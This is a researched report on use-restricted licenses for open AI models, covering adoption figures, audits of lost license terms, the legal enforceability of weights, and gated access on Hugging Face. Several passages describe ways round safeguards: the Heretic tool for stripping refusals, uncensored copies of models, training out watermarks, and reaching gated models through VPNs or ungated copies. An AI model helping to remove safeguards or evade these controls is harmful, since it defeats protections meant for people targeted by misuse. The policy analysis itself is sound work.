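By then the licenses' lists of restrictions had begun to diverge. McDuff and colleagues collected 77 clauses from seven licenses and found 22 distinct restrictions among them. Nearly all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, while only some restricted military or medical uses. They also interviewed four developers who had released well-known projects under such licenses. One said they lacked the expertise and resources for licensing. A roboticist needed a clause on physical destruction, which the existing licenses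 lacked.

The team responded by opening an online license generator in March 2024. A developer chooses what to license, accepts ten required restrictions and can add any of fifteen optional ones. By mid-May 2025 people had used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests, according to McDuff and colleagues. Research-only licenses were the most popular type. The IEEE, an engineering association, has also published a standard for use-restricted licenses, number 2840. Both efforts should make new licenses more consistent, but 308 is small compared with the tens of thousands of restricted models on Hugging Face.

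### How many models carry restrictions

Restricted licenses spread quickly at first. RAIL licenses covered 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when McDuff and colleagues found them on 41,700 of 174,163 licensed models. Another 3,566 models carried the Llama 2 license, which they counted separately. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

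The figure of 41,700 overstates how many times someone decided to restrict a model. A RAIL license requires people who build on a model to pass its restrictions on, so one popular model can lead to thousands of restricted versions whose makers never thought about licensing. Image generators were the most common type of model under a RAIL license, which the study attributes to Stable Diffusion.

The 2025 figures need more care, because the percentages have a different base from the headline number. McDuff and colleagues examined 1,704,180 models and reported that 12.1% had restricted licenses and 61.5% had open-source ones such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. But only about 650,000 of the models had any license. If the percentages referred to all 1.7 million, there would be more than a million open-source models, well above the number with a license of any kind. The base must therefore be the licensed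 models, which gives these approximate counts:

| | Models | Share of licensed models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted license | 79,000 | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| Open-source license | 400,000 | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| Other license | 172,000 | 26.4% | 10% |
| No license given | 1,054,000 | – | 62% |

The number of restricted models nearly doubled in about sixteen months, which the study describes as increasing adoption, but their share of licensed models fell by half, from 24% to 12%. The fall is probably slightly larger, because the 24% leaves out Llama 2, while the 2025 study says it treats all licenses with use restrictions as one group.

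A model with no listed license may still carry restrictions. If someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and leaves the license field blank, then under the original license's terms, its restrictions still apply to the result. The number of models under restricted terms could therefore be much higher than 79,000, but most people who download an unlabeled model would have no way of knowing whether it is restricted.

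### What the main families carry in late 2026

Permissive licenses have become more common among the leading language models since 2024. Developers choose the terms for each release separately, so the table lists the release as well as the model family.

| Family | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Muse (Meta) | Llama 4, 2025: own license with acceptable use policy | Muse Glimmer, 2026: Apache 2.0 |
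| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2: own terms with prohibited use policy | Gemma 4, 2026: Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3, 2024: own license with use restrictions | R1, 2025: MIT |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B builds, 2026: Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2, 2025: MIT with a branding condition | K3, 2026: own license with commercial conditions |
| GLM (Z.ai) | – | GLM-4.5, 2025: MIT |
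| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | – | gpt-oss-120b, 2025: Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Nemotron-4, 2024: Nvidia's own license | – |

Meta's change is the most striking because acceptable use policies became familiar through Llama more than through any other language model. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old" (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Competition seems to be a large part of the reason for the change. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg presented the release as a challenge to Chinese open models, and permissive terms make a model easier for other companies to adopt. Llama 4 remains under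 its old license.

Moonshot has added commercial conditions to its licenses, but these don't affect a fraudster working alone. Its K2 license required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets people deal in the model "without restriction", but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

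Nvidia still uses its own license on some releases, including *Kimi-K2.6-Eagle3*, an add-on for one of Moonshot's models. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's developers replaced the first restricted license with an open-source one and later returned to restrictions.

For language models, there is a limit to how much licenses can reduce misuse, even if they are well enforced, because someone who wants a capable model for writing scams can choose one whose license doesn't forbid it. Image models are different because many of the tools for making deepfakes descend from early versions of Stable Diffusion and inherited its terms.

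### Can a restricted model be "open"?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that an open-source license must allow any use. The principle comes from the free-software movement, whose first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. A modern program can contain hundreds of components by different authors, and if each author could forbid uses, anyone combining the components would have to check hundreds of lists of restrictions. The rule also keeps authors from deciding which kinds of work people may use their software for. This matters because what one person considers abuse, another may consider satire, security research or national defense.

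McDuff and colleagues write that the Open Source Initiative began work on a definition of open-source AI partly because RAIL licenses were spreading. The definition requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so an OpenRAIL model's use restrictions disqualify it, despite its name. Muse Glimmer has an approved license but still falls short because Meta released only the weights, as the head of the industry group OpenUK noted in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026).

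Supporters of restrictions don't really dispute the definition. Contractor and colleagues argue that a license states what its authors consider acceptable and gives the owner a legal basis for acting against those who ignore it. Some public bodies also favor such licenses. PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers highly open models with a license that rules out unethical use.

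A developer can get the first of these benefits without a restricted license. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source terms and separately asks users to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings. The case for putting restrictions in the license therefore depends mostly on the legal basis and whether anyone is likely to use it.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell sympathizes with that aim but doubts that OpenRAIL-M serves it well. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) accepts that a credible legal threat can deter people who can be identified and have something to lose, but he complains that the license leaves unclear who could make the threat. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online. The license obliged the company to make the restrictions "enforceable" but doesn't specify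 by whom. The company also had to "require" its users to comply, which might mean suing violators or only including the clause.

Mitchell outlines a stronger license that would make each developer in the chain enforce the restrictions, let the original authors intervene, and require people to report suspected violations. It would also state plainly that victims of misuse can enforce the terms themselves. He can't tell whether the current text would let the person being harassed sue.

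## Are license restrictions obeyed, and can they be enforced?

To sue his imagined harasser, Mitchell would first have to show that somebody had broken the license. One way to break a license is to pass the model on without its restrictions. Researchers can count how often this happens because license labels are public. The other way is to use the model for a forbidden purpose, but that usually happens on a private computer, where nobody can count it.

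### How often restrictions get lost

Three large audits have traced what happens to license terms as models are passed on and reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' licenses with those of the programs that use them. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face and compared each model's license with its parent's. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models labeled with a permissive license include the license's text.

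| Audit | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links between a model and a GitHub program that loads it | 35.5% had conflicting licenses |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 320,065 links between a model and its parent | 15% had different licenses |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD | 3.2% included both the license text and a copyright notice |

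For the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues started with records of 1.6 million models, took the 9,112 with more than 20 likes, and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They checked the structure of the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, since a name might appear only in a comment. That left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then used software to compare each repository's license files with the model's license.

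Of the 128,568 license conflicts found, 109,214 involved a permissively licensed program using a model under an AI-specific license, which often restricts use. Most of the rest involved non-commercial or share-alike terms, which have little to do with misuse. Only 0.4% of the programs that used a model under an AI-specific license kept a license of that type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When the team applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%, which is surely too low because the table is for ordinary software and largely leaves out AI licenses. But the higher figure is based on the assumption that a program must include the model's terms even if its own code is under a different license. That makes sense for a program that comes with the weights, but less so for one that contains only the model's name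 and downloads the files from Hugging Face when someone runs it, because the user then gets the model from its own page, license included. The audit counts both kinds of program the same way, so it probably overstates how often programmers break a license, though it does show that they hardly ever repeat the restrictions.

Comparing models with their parents largely avoids this problem, since a fine-tuned model is an altered copy of its parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues found about 48,000 cases where a model's license differed from its parent's. They arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best explained these changes, and 84% of changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Seven of the first eight licenses were versions of Gemma's, Llama's or OpenRAIL, while Apache 2.0 came thirteenth. The general OpenRAIL label was an exception, coming sixteenth.

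Some of these changes are legal. Nobody is harmed when an MIT model's descendant carries an Apache label, and OpenRAIL allows a new license that repeats the old restrictions. On the other hand, the map misses derivatives that name no parent, and people who drop the license may often omit the parent too. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs "the specter of legal enforcement". They may be right, but they measured labels, not motives, and developers carelessly picking a license from a menu would produce much the same pattern.

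The 2026 audit tested a much easier obligation. MIT, Apache and BSD licenses let people do nearly anything with a model if they keep the license text and copyright notice with it. Only 171 of the 4,077 models had the full text, and 132 had both the text and the notice. The 15 most-followed verified organizations in the sample did no better, as only 7 of their 462 models and datasets complied. One popular Apache-labeled model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had no license text to pass on to the 907 programs in the sample that used it.

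GitHub programs did far better, with 74.2% including both items. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the two sites explains much of the gap. GitHub users expect to find a file called LICENSE, whereas Hugging Face treats the license mainly as a label on the model card. Even when a model included everything, only 121 of 2,104 links to programs preserved its notice. None of this is misuse, and the audit covers no use-restricted licenses. But a missing license file matters more when it lists forbidden uses, and there is little reason to think people take more care with use-restricted licenses.

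### From Gemma to an MIT-licensed app

Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models require anyone who shares a model or a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement. They also forbid sexually explicit content, with sexual chatbots as an example. According to Laufer and colleagues, derivatives of Gemma models that change license most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains any such rule.

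Suppose a hobbyist accepts Google's terms, fine-tunes Gemma 2 on romance novels and uploads the result under the Apache 2.0 license. A programmer who wants a model without restrictions finds it by filtering Hugging Face by license, builds a chat program around it and publishes the program under the MIT license. A company then sells her program as a sexual chatbot.

The company is doing something Google forbade, but neither the company nor the programmer has seen Google's terms. Only the hobbyist agreed to them, and he may have picked the wrong label by mistake. Google could ask Hugging Face to correct the label, or sue him for failing to pass on the agreement. Whether Google could also stop the company depends on whether it has a right in the weights that binds people who never agreed to its terms.

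### A military chatbot built on Llama

The best-known forbidden use of an open model came to light because the users published a paper about it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 13B. They designed it to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. It is unclear from the paper whether the military had put it into service. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy.

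Meta could do little beyond that statement. It could terminate the researchers' license, ask hubs to remove any published copy of ChatBIT and try to refuse the institutes further downloads, but none of this would affect the files the researchers already had. Meta could have sued in California, where its Llama agreements require disputes to be heard, but a military institute might claim immunity as part of a foreign state, and Meta could hardly count on a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment against it. Meta had released the first LLaMA and Llama 2 in a 13-billion-parameter size under different terms, so a court would first have had to decide which agreement applied.

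Within days of the report, Meta announced that it would let American defense agencies and their contractors use Llama. The Chinese researchers had already used the model without permission, so the ban on military use had held back only the American contractors who wouldn't do the same.

### Finding the use and the user

To enforce a restriction, a licensor has to detect the forbidden use, identify the user, have a legal claim against that person, find a court that can hear the case, and obtain an effective remedy. In the ChatBIT case, the first two steps took no effort because the researchers had published a paper under their own names.

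Most misuse leaves much less evidence. If a man makes fake nudes on his own computer and the images circulate, it may be impossible to tell which of several thousand related models made them. Misuse is even harder to detect in text. Llama 4's acceptable use policy forbids fake reviews, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, but a competent fake review looks like a real one. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that an email written to steal a password can be identical to an innocent one. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, call the tools for tracking whether people obey them "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find a restricted model inside a program, but they can't detect what people do with the program. The team suggests a public forum where people could report suspected violations.

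They also mention model fingerprinting, a way of recognizing a model after someone has altered or renamed it. In one method, from Xu and colleagues' *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the developer trains the model before release to give a fixed, peculiar reply to a secret prompt. If the developer later sends that prompt to a suspect chatbot and gets the same reply, the chatbot almost certainly runs on the developer's model or a descendant of it. Xu and colleagues found that such fingerprints could survive further training.

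In the Gemma example, Google could use a fingerprint to tell that the company's chatbot came from Gemma despite the Apache label. But the method only works if the developer planted the fingerprint before release and can send prompts to the suspect model, so it wouldn't work on a model running on a private laptop. It also doesn't show what the model is used for, so a positive result would look the same for a sexual chatbot and a tutoring service.

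Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's output, could connect a particular image or text to a model. That would be more useful against deepfakes, where the output is often the only evidence. With open weights, though, users run the software themselves and can switch off any watermark it adds. Developers can build some watermarks into an image model's weights, but a determined user can try to train them out. McDuff and colleagues say fingerprints and watermarks may help "in time".

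Even a perfect match between an image and a model wouldn't identify the person who made the image. Businesses are easier to find because they advertise and take payments. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Any developer whose license forbade this use could have looked for the same sites.

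### Does anyone own the weights?

Once a licensor has found the user, enforcement depends on what legal right the licensor holds. Copyright applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner, while a contract applies only to people who agreed to it. If Google has copyright in Gemma's weights, the chatbot company may need Google's permission regardless of the label. If Google has no copyright in them, the hobbyist's mistake may mean that Google can't enforce its terms against the company.

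Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. Their first reason is that the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without creative control by a human. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer training a model is in much the same position.

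Their second reason is that copyright doesn't protect procedures, systems or methods of operation. Weights are in effect a very long formula for turning an input into an output, so a court could treat them as purely functional even if it found that they had a human author.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work either, because developers rarely own the data and collecting everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases, but it is far from clear that a file of weights counts as a database. The claim would also be awkward for companies defending themselves against authors and artists who argue that models contain copies of their work.

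Copyright probably does cover the software that runs the model, because people write it. But users can run the same weights with other software, so owning the original program gives the developer little control.

The best argument that copyright protects model weights compares them to ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright protects a program's machine-readable code, the ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read. A compiler generates that code automatically, much as training generates weights, and a person who downloads a model copies the entire file. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original version of the weights. This seems right for a model trained on a vast scrape of the web. It is less obvious for a small model whose maker chose every training example by hand,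 although even that maker would not have chosen the weights themselves.

A second reply is that courts have enforced open-source licenses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that terms in such a license can be enforceable copyright conditions. In 2024, a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GPL. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues rely partly on such cases when they call the law on distributing models inside programs "more settled". But the cases concerned code that people had written. They show how strongly a license could be enforced if copyright covered model weights, but not whether it does.

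Copyright would also protect some license terms better than others. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another US appeals court held that breaking a license term counts as infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. The owner can enforce other terms only as a contract. A duty to include the license when sharing a model is clearly connected to distribution, but a promise not to harass anyone with the model's output has a much weaker connection to any exclusive right. Even if courts decide that copyright covers model weights, developers may find it easier to act against people who share a model without its restrictions than against people who misuse it.

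### How far a contract reaches

Without copyright, a licensor has to rely on contract. American courts generally enforce terms that a person has clicked to accept, as people must do to download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages. Terms that merely appear on a site usually don't bind anyone. Many copies come from places that don't require agreement, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license altered or missing. The lost labels in the audits matter for misuse because each one removes a point at which the next user might have agreed to the restrictions.

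A licensor that can prove agreement may still lose, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright, including contract claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims are preempted. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago let a company enforce a ban on commercial use of a database that copyright didn't protect. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics site Genius's attempt to enforce its terms against Google, because Genius was in effect claiming control over lyrics that belonged to others. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further and dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create rights that Congress had chosen not to grant.

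Restrictions on harmful use are more likely to hold up in court than other terms. A ban on using a model to train a competitor is close to a ban on copying, and Henderson and Lemley expect many courts to reject it. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy and reputation, which copyright doesn't cover, and Alsup himself wrote that privacy laws should survive. Henderson and Lemley accept that judges may enforce such terms on public policy grounds. Their conclusion about misuse is therefore less sweeping than their title suggests. Someone who made deepfakes might well lose in court if they had clicked "I accept", but probably has no contract to break if they downloaded a relabeled copy.

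Henderson and Lemley found little help in other laws. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, people don't violate the federal hacking statute merely by misusing something they had permission to access. Someone who removes the filter from an image model already has the whole model, so they doubt that this counts as hacking. The law against breaking digital locks is no more promising, because the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards isn't the type of circumvention that law forbids.

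### What a developer would gain by suing

If Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, identified and sued a man who had accepted its terms and then made fake nudes of a colleague, a court could order him to stop and delete the model. The company would find it harder to win damages, because it would have to show its own losses, and the person harmed was the colleague. Winning the case also wouldn't remove the model from anyone else's computer.

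Henderson and Lemley regard the many people who use Stable Diffusion for such images as perfect test cases, yet they know of no suit by a licensor. A likely reason is that the companies don't want the precedent. Many train their models on material from websites whose own terms forbid scraping. Those websites could cite a ruling that enforces terms of use strictly against the companies, while a loss on preemption would weaken every other term the companies rely on. Cost is a less likely reason and at most a partial one, since some licensors are among the richest companies in the world and a few lawyers might take such cases for free.

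### What licensors have done so far

In January 2024 OpenAI enforced its rules by banning the account of a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate, for a group supporting him. Developers of open weights have no equivalent way to cut off a user. Meta sent copyright notices over leaked copies of the first LLaMA, but those concerned unauthorized distribution, not how anyone used the model.

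In 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a restriction on harmful use. No such lawsuit appears to have become public by December 2026, although a private settlement or arbitration could easily go unnoticed.

In the clearest known case of a use restriction leading to a takedown, Hugging Face removed a singing Xi Jinping model without any court involvement. A hub can refuse to host a file for almost any reason, so it can act on a license that a judge might not enforce.

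Meta has also sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes software for removing language models' refusals. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project responded by deleting its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the notice came through a service provider acting for Meta. AI Productivity sees this as a sign that Meta is now willing to enforce Llama's restrictions. That may be so, but these brief secondhand accounts don't establish which term Meta relied on. Llama's license also sets rules for naming derivatives and supplying a copy of the agreement, so the notice may not have concerned a forbidden use.

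The Heretic case shows that a legal threat can work without being tested in court. A volunteer with a public project has little reason to fight one of the world's largest companies over an unsettled point of copyright law. An anonymous person making deepfakes at home has much less to fear, because a company can't easily send a legal notice to someone it can't identify.

The same pressure can affect people doing useful work. Midjourney once warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". At the time, researchers were testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company dropped the wording after they objected. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalize companies for using unenforceable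 ones.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly. San Francisco's suit against the deepfake websites already works this way. It relies on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city doesn't need to prove that anyone owns the models or agreed to a license. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with license terms to protect hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. A developer covered by the act must require its licensees to keep the labeling function, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it. The act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system.

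## How does gated access work, and whom does it stop?

American courts generally enforce terms that a person has clicked to accept, and a gate requires that click. The model's owner can also set up the gate to keep some people out altogether.

### What the owner sets and what the visitor gives

Any owner can gate a model on Hugging Face by switching on access requests in its settings. Visitors can still read the model's description, but they have to log in and apply before they can download the files. According to Hugging Face's guide *Gated models*, every applicant shares a username and email address with the owner, who can add other fields to the form. A sample form in the guide collects the applicant's company, country and purpose ("Research", "Education" or "Other"), and includes a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use. The guide describes no check on the answers, so any checking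 is up to the owner.

Access belongs to one person's account, so each member of a research team has to apply separately. They can apply only through a browser. To download the files with a program afterwards, they need an access token, a secret code that identifies the account.

Approval is automatic unless the owner changes the setting, so by default anyone who submits the form gets the files at once, whatever they wrote in it. Google uses this kind of gate for Gemma 3. Visitors log in and agree to Google's license, and the *Gemma 3 model card* states that "Requests are processed immediately". Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page shows the full license agreement and acceptable use policy above the model description, and visitors have to share contact details to continue.

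Under manual approval, each request waits in a list until the owner accepts or rejects it, but a script can make the decision for the owner. When Meta first released Llama 2, people had to apply on Meta's own website. Other owners can take applications elsewhere, collect applicants' Hugging Face usernames, and have a script approve those who meet the conditions. They can use the same method to charge for access.

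Owners of gated models can also block visitors from the European Union, which is useful if a license forbids distribution there. Hugging Face works out a visitor's location from their IP address, so someone there could probably get past the block by using a VPN to make their traffic appear to come from outside the EU.

### What the owner can log and take back

The owner can download a file of all access requests, with each applicant's username, display name, email address, request time and status. The display name is whatever the applicant put on their profile. The file doesn't show whether the applicant downloaded the model or what they did with it.

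This limits how well a gate can make misuse traceable. If a man makes fake nudes with a popular gated image model, an investigator who obtained the owner's access records would find him among a huge number of innocent people. Such records would be much more useful if the model had only forty approved users and the owner had confirmed their employers.

Owners can withdraw access at any time and without notice, even from people the system approved automatically. Users who lose access can't download the model again, get later versions, or submit another request from that account. Withdrawal could also break a program that fetches the model from the hub whenever it starts.

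Revoking someone's access has no effect on a copy they have already downloaded. The license may require them to delete it, as Llama's does, but the model's owner can't delete the file remotely or see whether they have deleted it. They can also give the file to someone else, who never appears in the owner's records.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's gate for the first LLaMA was stricter than most current ones. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced the model and invited researchers to apply for the weights. It considered requests case by case from people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

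About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download files from other users' computers instead of a central site, so no single host can take it down. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a program that people were using to download the leaked files. But Meta couldn't recall the copies people already had or stop them from sharing those copies through the torrent. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA on a laptop. The GGUF file format was later developed as part of that project.

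Meta's review may well have kept out most of the people it was meant to, but only for a week. Gated access that releases the files works only if every approved person keeps them private and secure, which becomes less likely as the group grows. The leaker doesn't seem to have been publicly identified, so it is unclear whether Meta's application records helped identify them.

Meta largely stopped limiting access to a small group of chosen researchers when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. People still filled in a form, but the license allowed most businesses to use the model, and approval usually came quickly. For most applicants, the gate had become a way to record their acceptance of Meta's terms, although Meta still turns some people away.

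### How common gates are

The best figures come from Longpre and colleagues, whose trained annotators examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. These models account for about half of all downloads since 2020. In 2025, 2.4% of downloads were of gated models that only required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required them to provide information. The total of 3.6% was up from almost nothing in 2022.

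Longpre and colleagues say gating is rising, which is true if 2025 is compared with all the earlier years together. The trend is less clear year by year, since the share for gates that only require acceptance rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025. The data end in August 2025 and cover only popular models, so they don't measure how many of the millions of little-used models have gates.

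In the same data, models under licenses with an acceptable use policy made up 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Even if every gated download were of one of these models, more than three-fifths of their downloads would have involved no gate. The people who made those downloads may never have agreed to the policy.

For 2026 there are only scattered examples of which models are gated. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a medical study that ran 22 open models in June, found that the Qwen3, Mistral and Phi models it used had permissive licenses and no gate. The Llama and Gemma 2 models and their medical offshoots had custom licenses that users must accept, and several were also gated. If gates mostly accompany custom licenses, they should become rarer among leading language models now that Meta and Google have released newer models under Apache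 2.0.

The Swiss model Apertus is an exception. Its developers, a group of public universities and a supercomputing center, release the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that they distribute the weights through a gate that records agreement to an acceptable use policy. Visitors to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page share their contact details and accept both the license and the policy. The restrictions depend entirely on the gate, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone republish the model, and a person who downloads an ungated copy hasn't agreed to the policy.

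Users do at least notice gates. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of what people write about language models on Hugging Face, counted 85 mentions of access permission, mostly from users requesting access, and five of licensing, a category that includes whether people may use a model commercially, modify it or redistribute it.

### The ungated copy next door

Hugging Face doesn't automatically extend a gate to copies or derivatives of the gated model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of one of Meta's most popular models, illustrates the consequences.

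In July 2026, the hub's family tree for this model listed 2,831 fine-tuned versions, according to basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page. An older copy of GaiaNet's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF* page shows 268 quantized versions. Both totals are rough, since the tree counts basecompute's version as fine-tuned although it is a compressed build. Neither total separates gated versions from ungated ones.

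At least some popular copies of Meta's gated Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model are not gated themselves. A user called bartowski, who compresses models for home computers, publishes a set of quantized copies that had about 201,000 downloads in a March 2026 listing, *recent highlights*. One typed command downloads and runs one of them in Ollama. The lmstudio-community account, which supplies models for the app LM Studio, has duplicated bartowski's files, and its *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF* page offers these copies of copies without any request to accept terms.

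One person used such a copy after Meta turned them down. They wrote to bartowski, in *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF*, that Meta "won't give me the permission" to use the official repository. They had chosen a compressed file and needed only a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces a model can process. They asked whether one they had found in another ungated repository would match, and bartowski replied that it would.

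People on Hugging Face's forum recommend ungated copies as a routine fix for access problems. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread from November 2024, a user had been waiting for access to several Llama models and had received an error message from Meta's website. Another user suggested looking for an ungated version, such as those uploaded by Unsloth.

Full-size copies can lose the gate too, not just compressed ones. In March 2025 Unsloth published a full-size copy of Google's gated Gemma 3. Unsloth's *gemma-3-27b-it* page kept the Gemma license label but listed the files with no gate notice. Uploaders can choose to keep a gate. The maker of *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the Swiss model, added an automatic one that repeats the original's terms.

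Someone who uploads a copy of Llama 3.1 without a gate may still be following its license. The license requires uploaders to include the agreement with the model, but not to make each recipient click to accept it. Meta tries to cover people who never clicked by making the agreement take effect on "access to the Llama Materials", but that wording may not help much in court.

A gate on the original page therefore mostly stops people who need the official files, such as a company with cautious lawyers or a scientist who has to document exactly which model they used. It may also stop a beginner who doesn't know that copies exist. Someone planning to misuse the model has more reason than most to prefer an ungated copy, because they can get it without leaving a name. Removing the original doesn't help much either once copies are circulating. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that models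 with their safeguards removed persist through copies, regardless of what happens to the version they came from.

Even on the official page, passing an automatic gate means filling in a one-minute form, which is a small part of the work and won't stop a fraudster willing to do the rest. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to write fraudulent emails in the style of two people whose messages are in the public Enron archive. Their method needs a graphics card that costs about $1,200 and a few hours of training. In an earlier test of the method, people judged more than half of the generated emails genuine when the model had trained on only 75 real ones.

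### Gates that check who is asking

Some owners check applicants' qualifications. The Shah Lab at Stanford University hosts several medical models on Hugging Face, and its form asks for details such as valid ethics training. This tells the lab more than a ticked box would, but somebody has to read the forms. In *Gated Models*, a member of the lab explains that it rejects some people because of errors in their forms and can't tell them why through the website. Staff could attach a reason through Hugging Face's programming interface, but the applicant still saw only a general rejection message. Rejected users can't apply again, so a qualified doctor who makes a mistake on the form may have to contact the lab another way. The lab can then add the doctor manually.

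Meta's decisions can be just as hard to understand. In 2026 a robotics researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology, posting as hallowheart, asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* described the work as non-commercial and offered more information. The United States has restricted exports to that university since 2020, which might explain the refusal. If so, Meta was screening by institution and stopped a person who gave a real affiliation. Someone at the same university who wrote "student" and used a private email address might have got through.

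A user can also get access to a model on one site but not on another. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained access on Meta's site but not on Hugging Face. Another forum member replied that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene, because the model's owner decides who gets access, and added that other copies were available.

These posts show what kinds of delay and confusion honest users can face, but not how often, because users who get access immediately have little reason to write about it.

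For models with more dangerous abilities, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter version. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Researchers who download the weights can leak them, as happened with LLaMA. Using a model on the developer's servers avoids that risk, but it also prevents people from freely inspecting or altering the weights, which is often why researchers want an open model.

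Under managed access, a model's owner reviews applicants before releasing the model to them. A prominent example in biology is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. In November 2024 the company published the code but required researchers to apply for the weights. It decides on each request at its own discretion, and said it aimed to reply within two or three working days. Approved users may use the weights only for non-commercial projects and may not pass them on. The wait is a minor burden for a university biologist, but a company can't use the weights for its own research at all.

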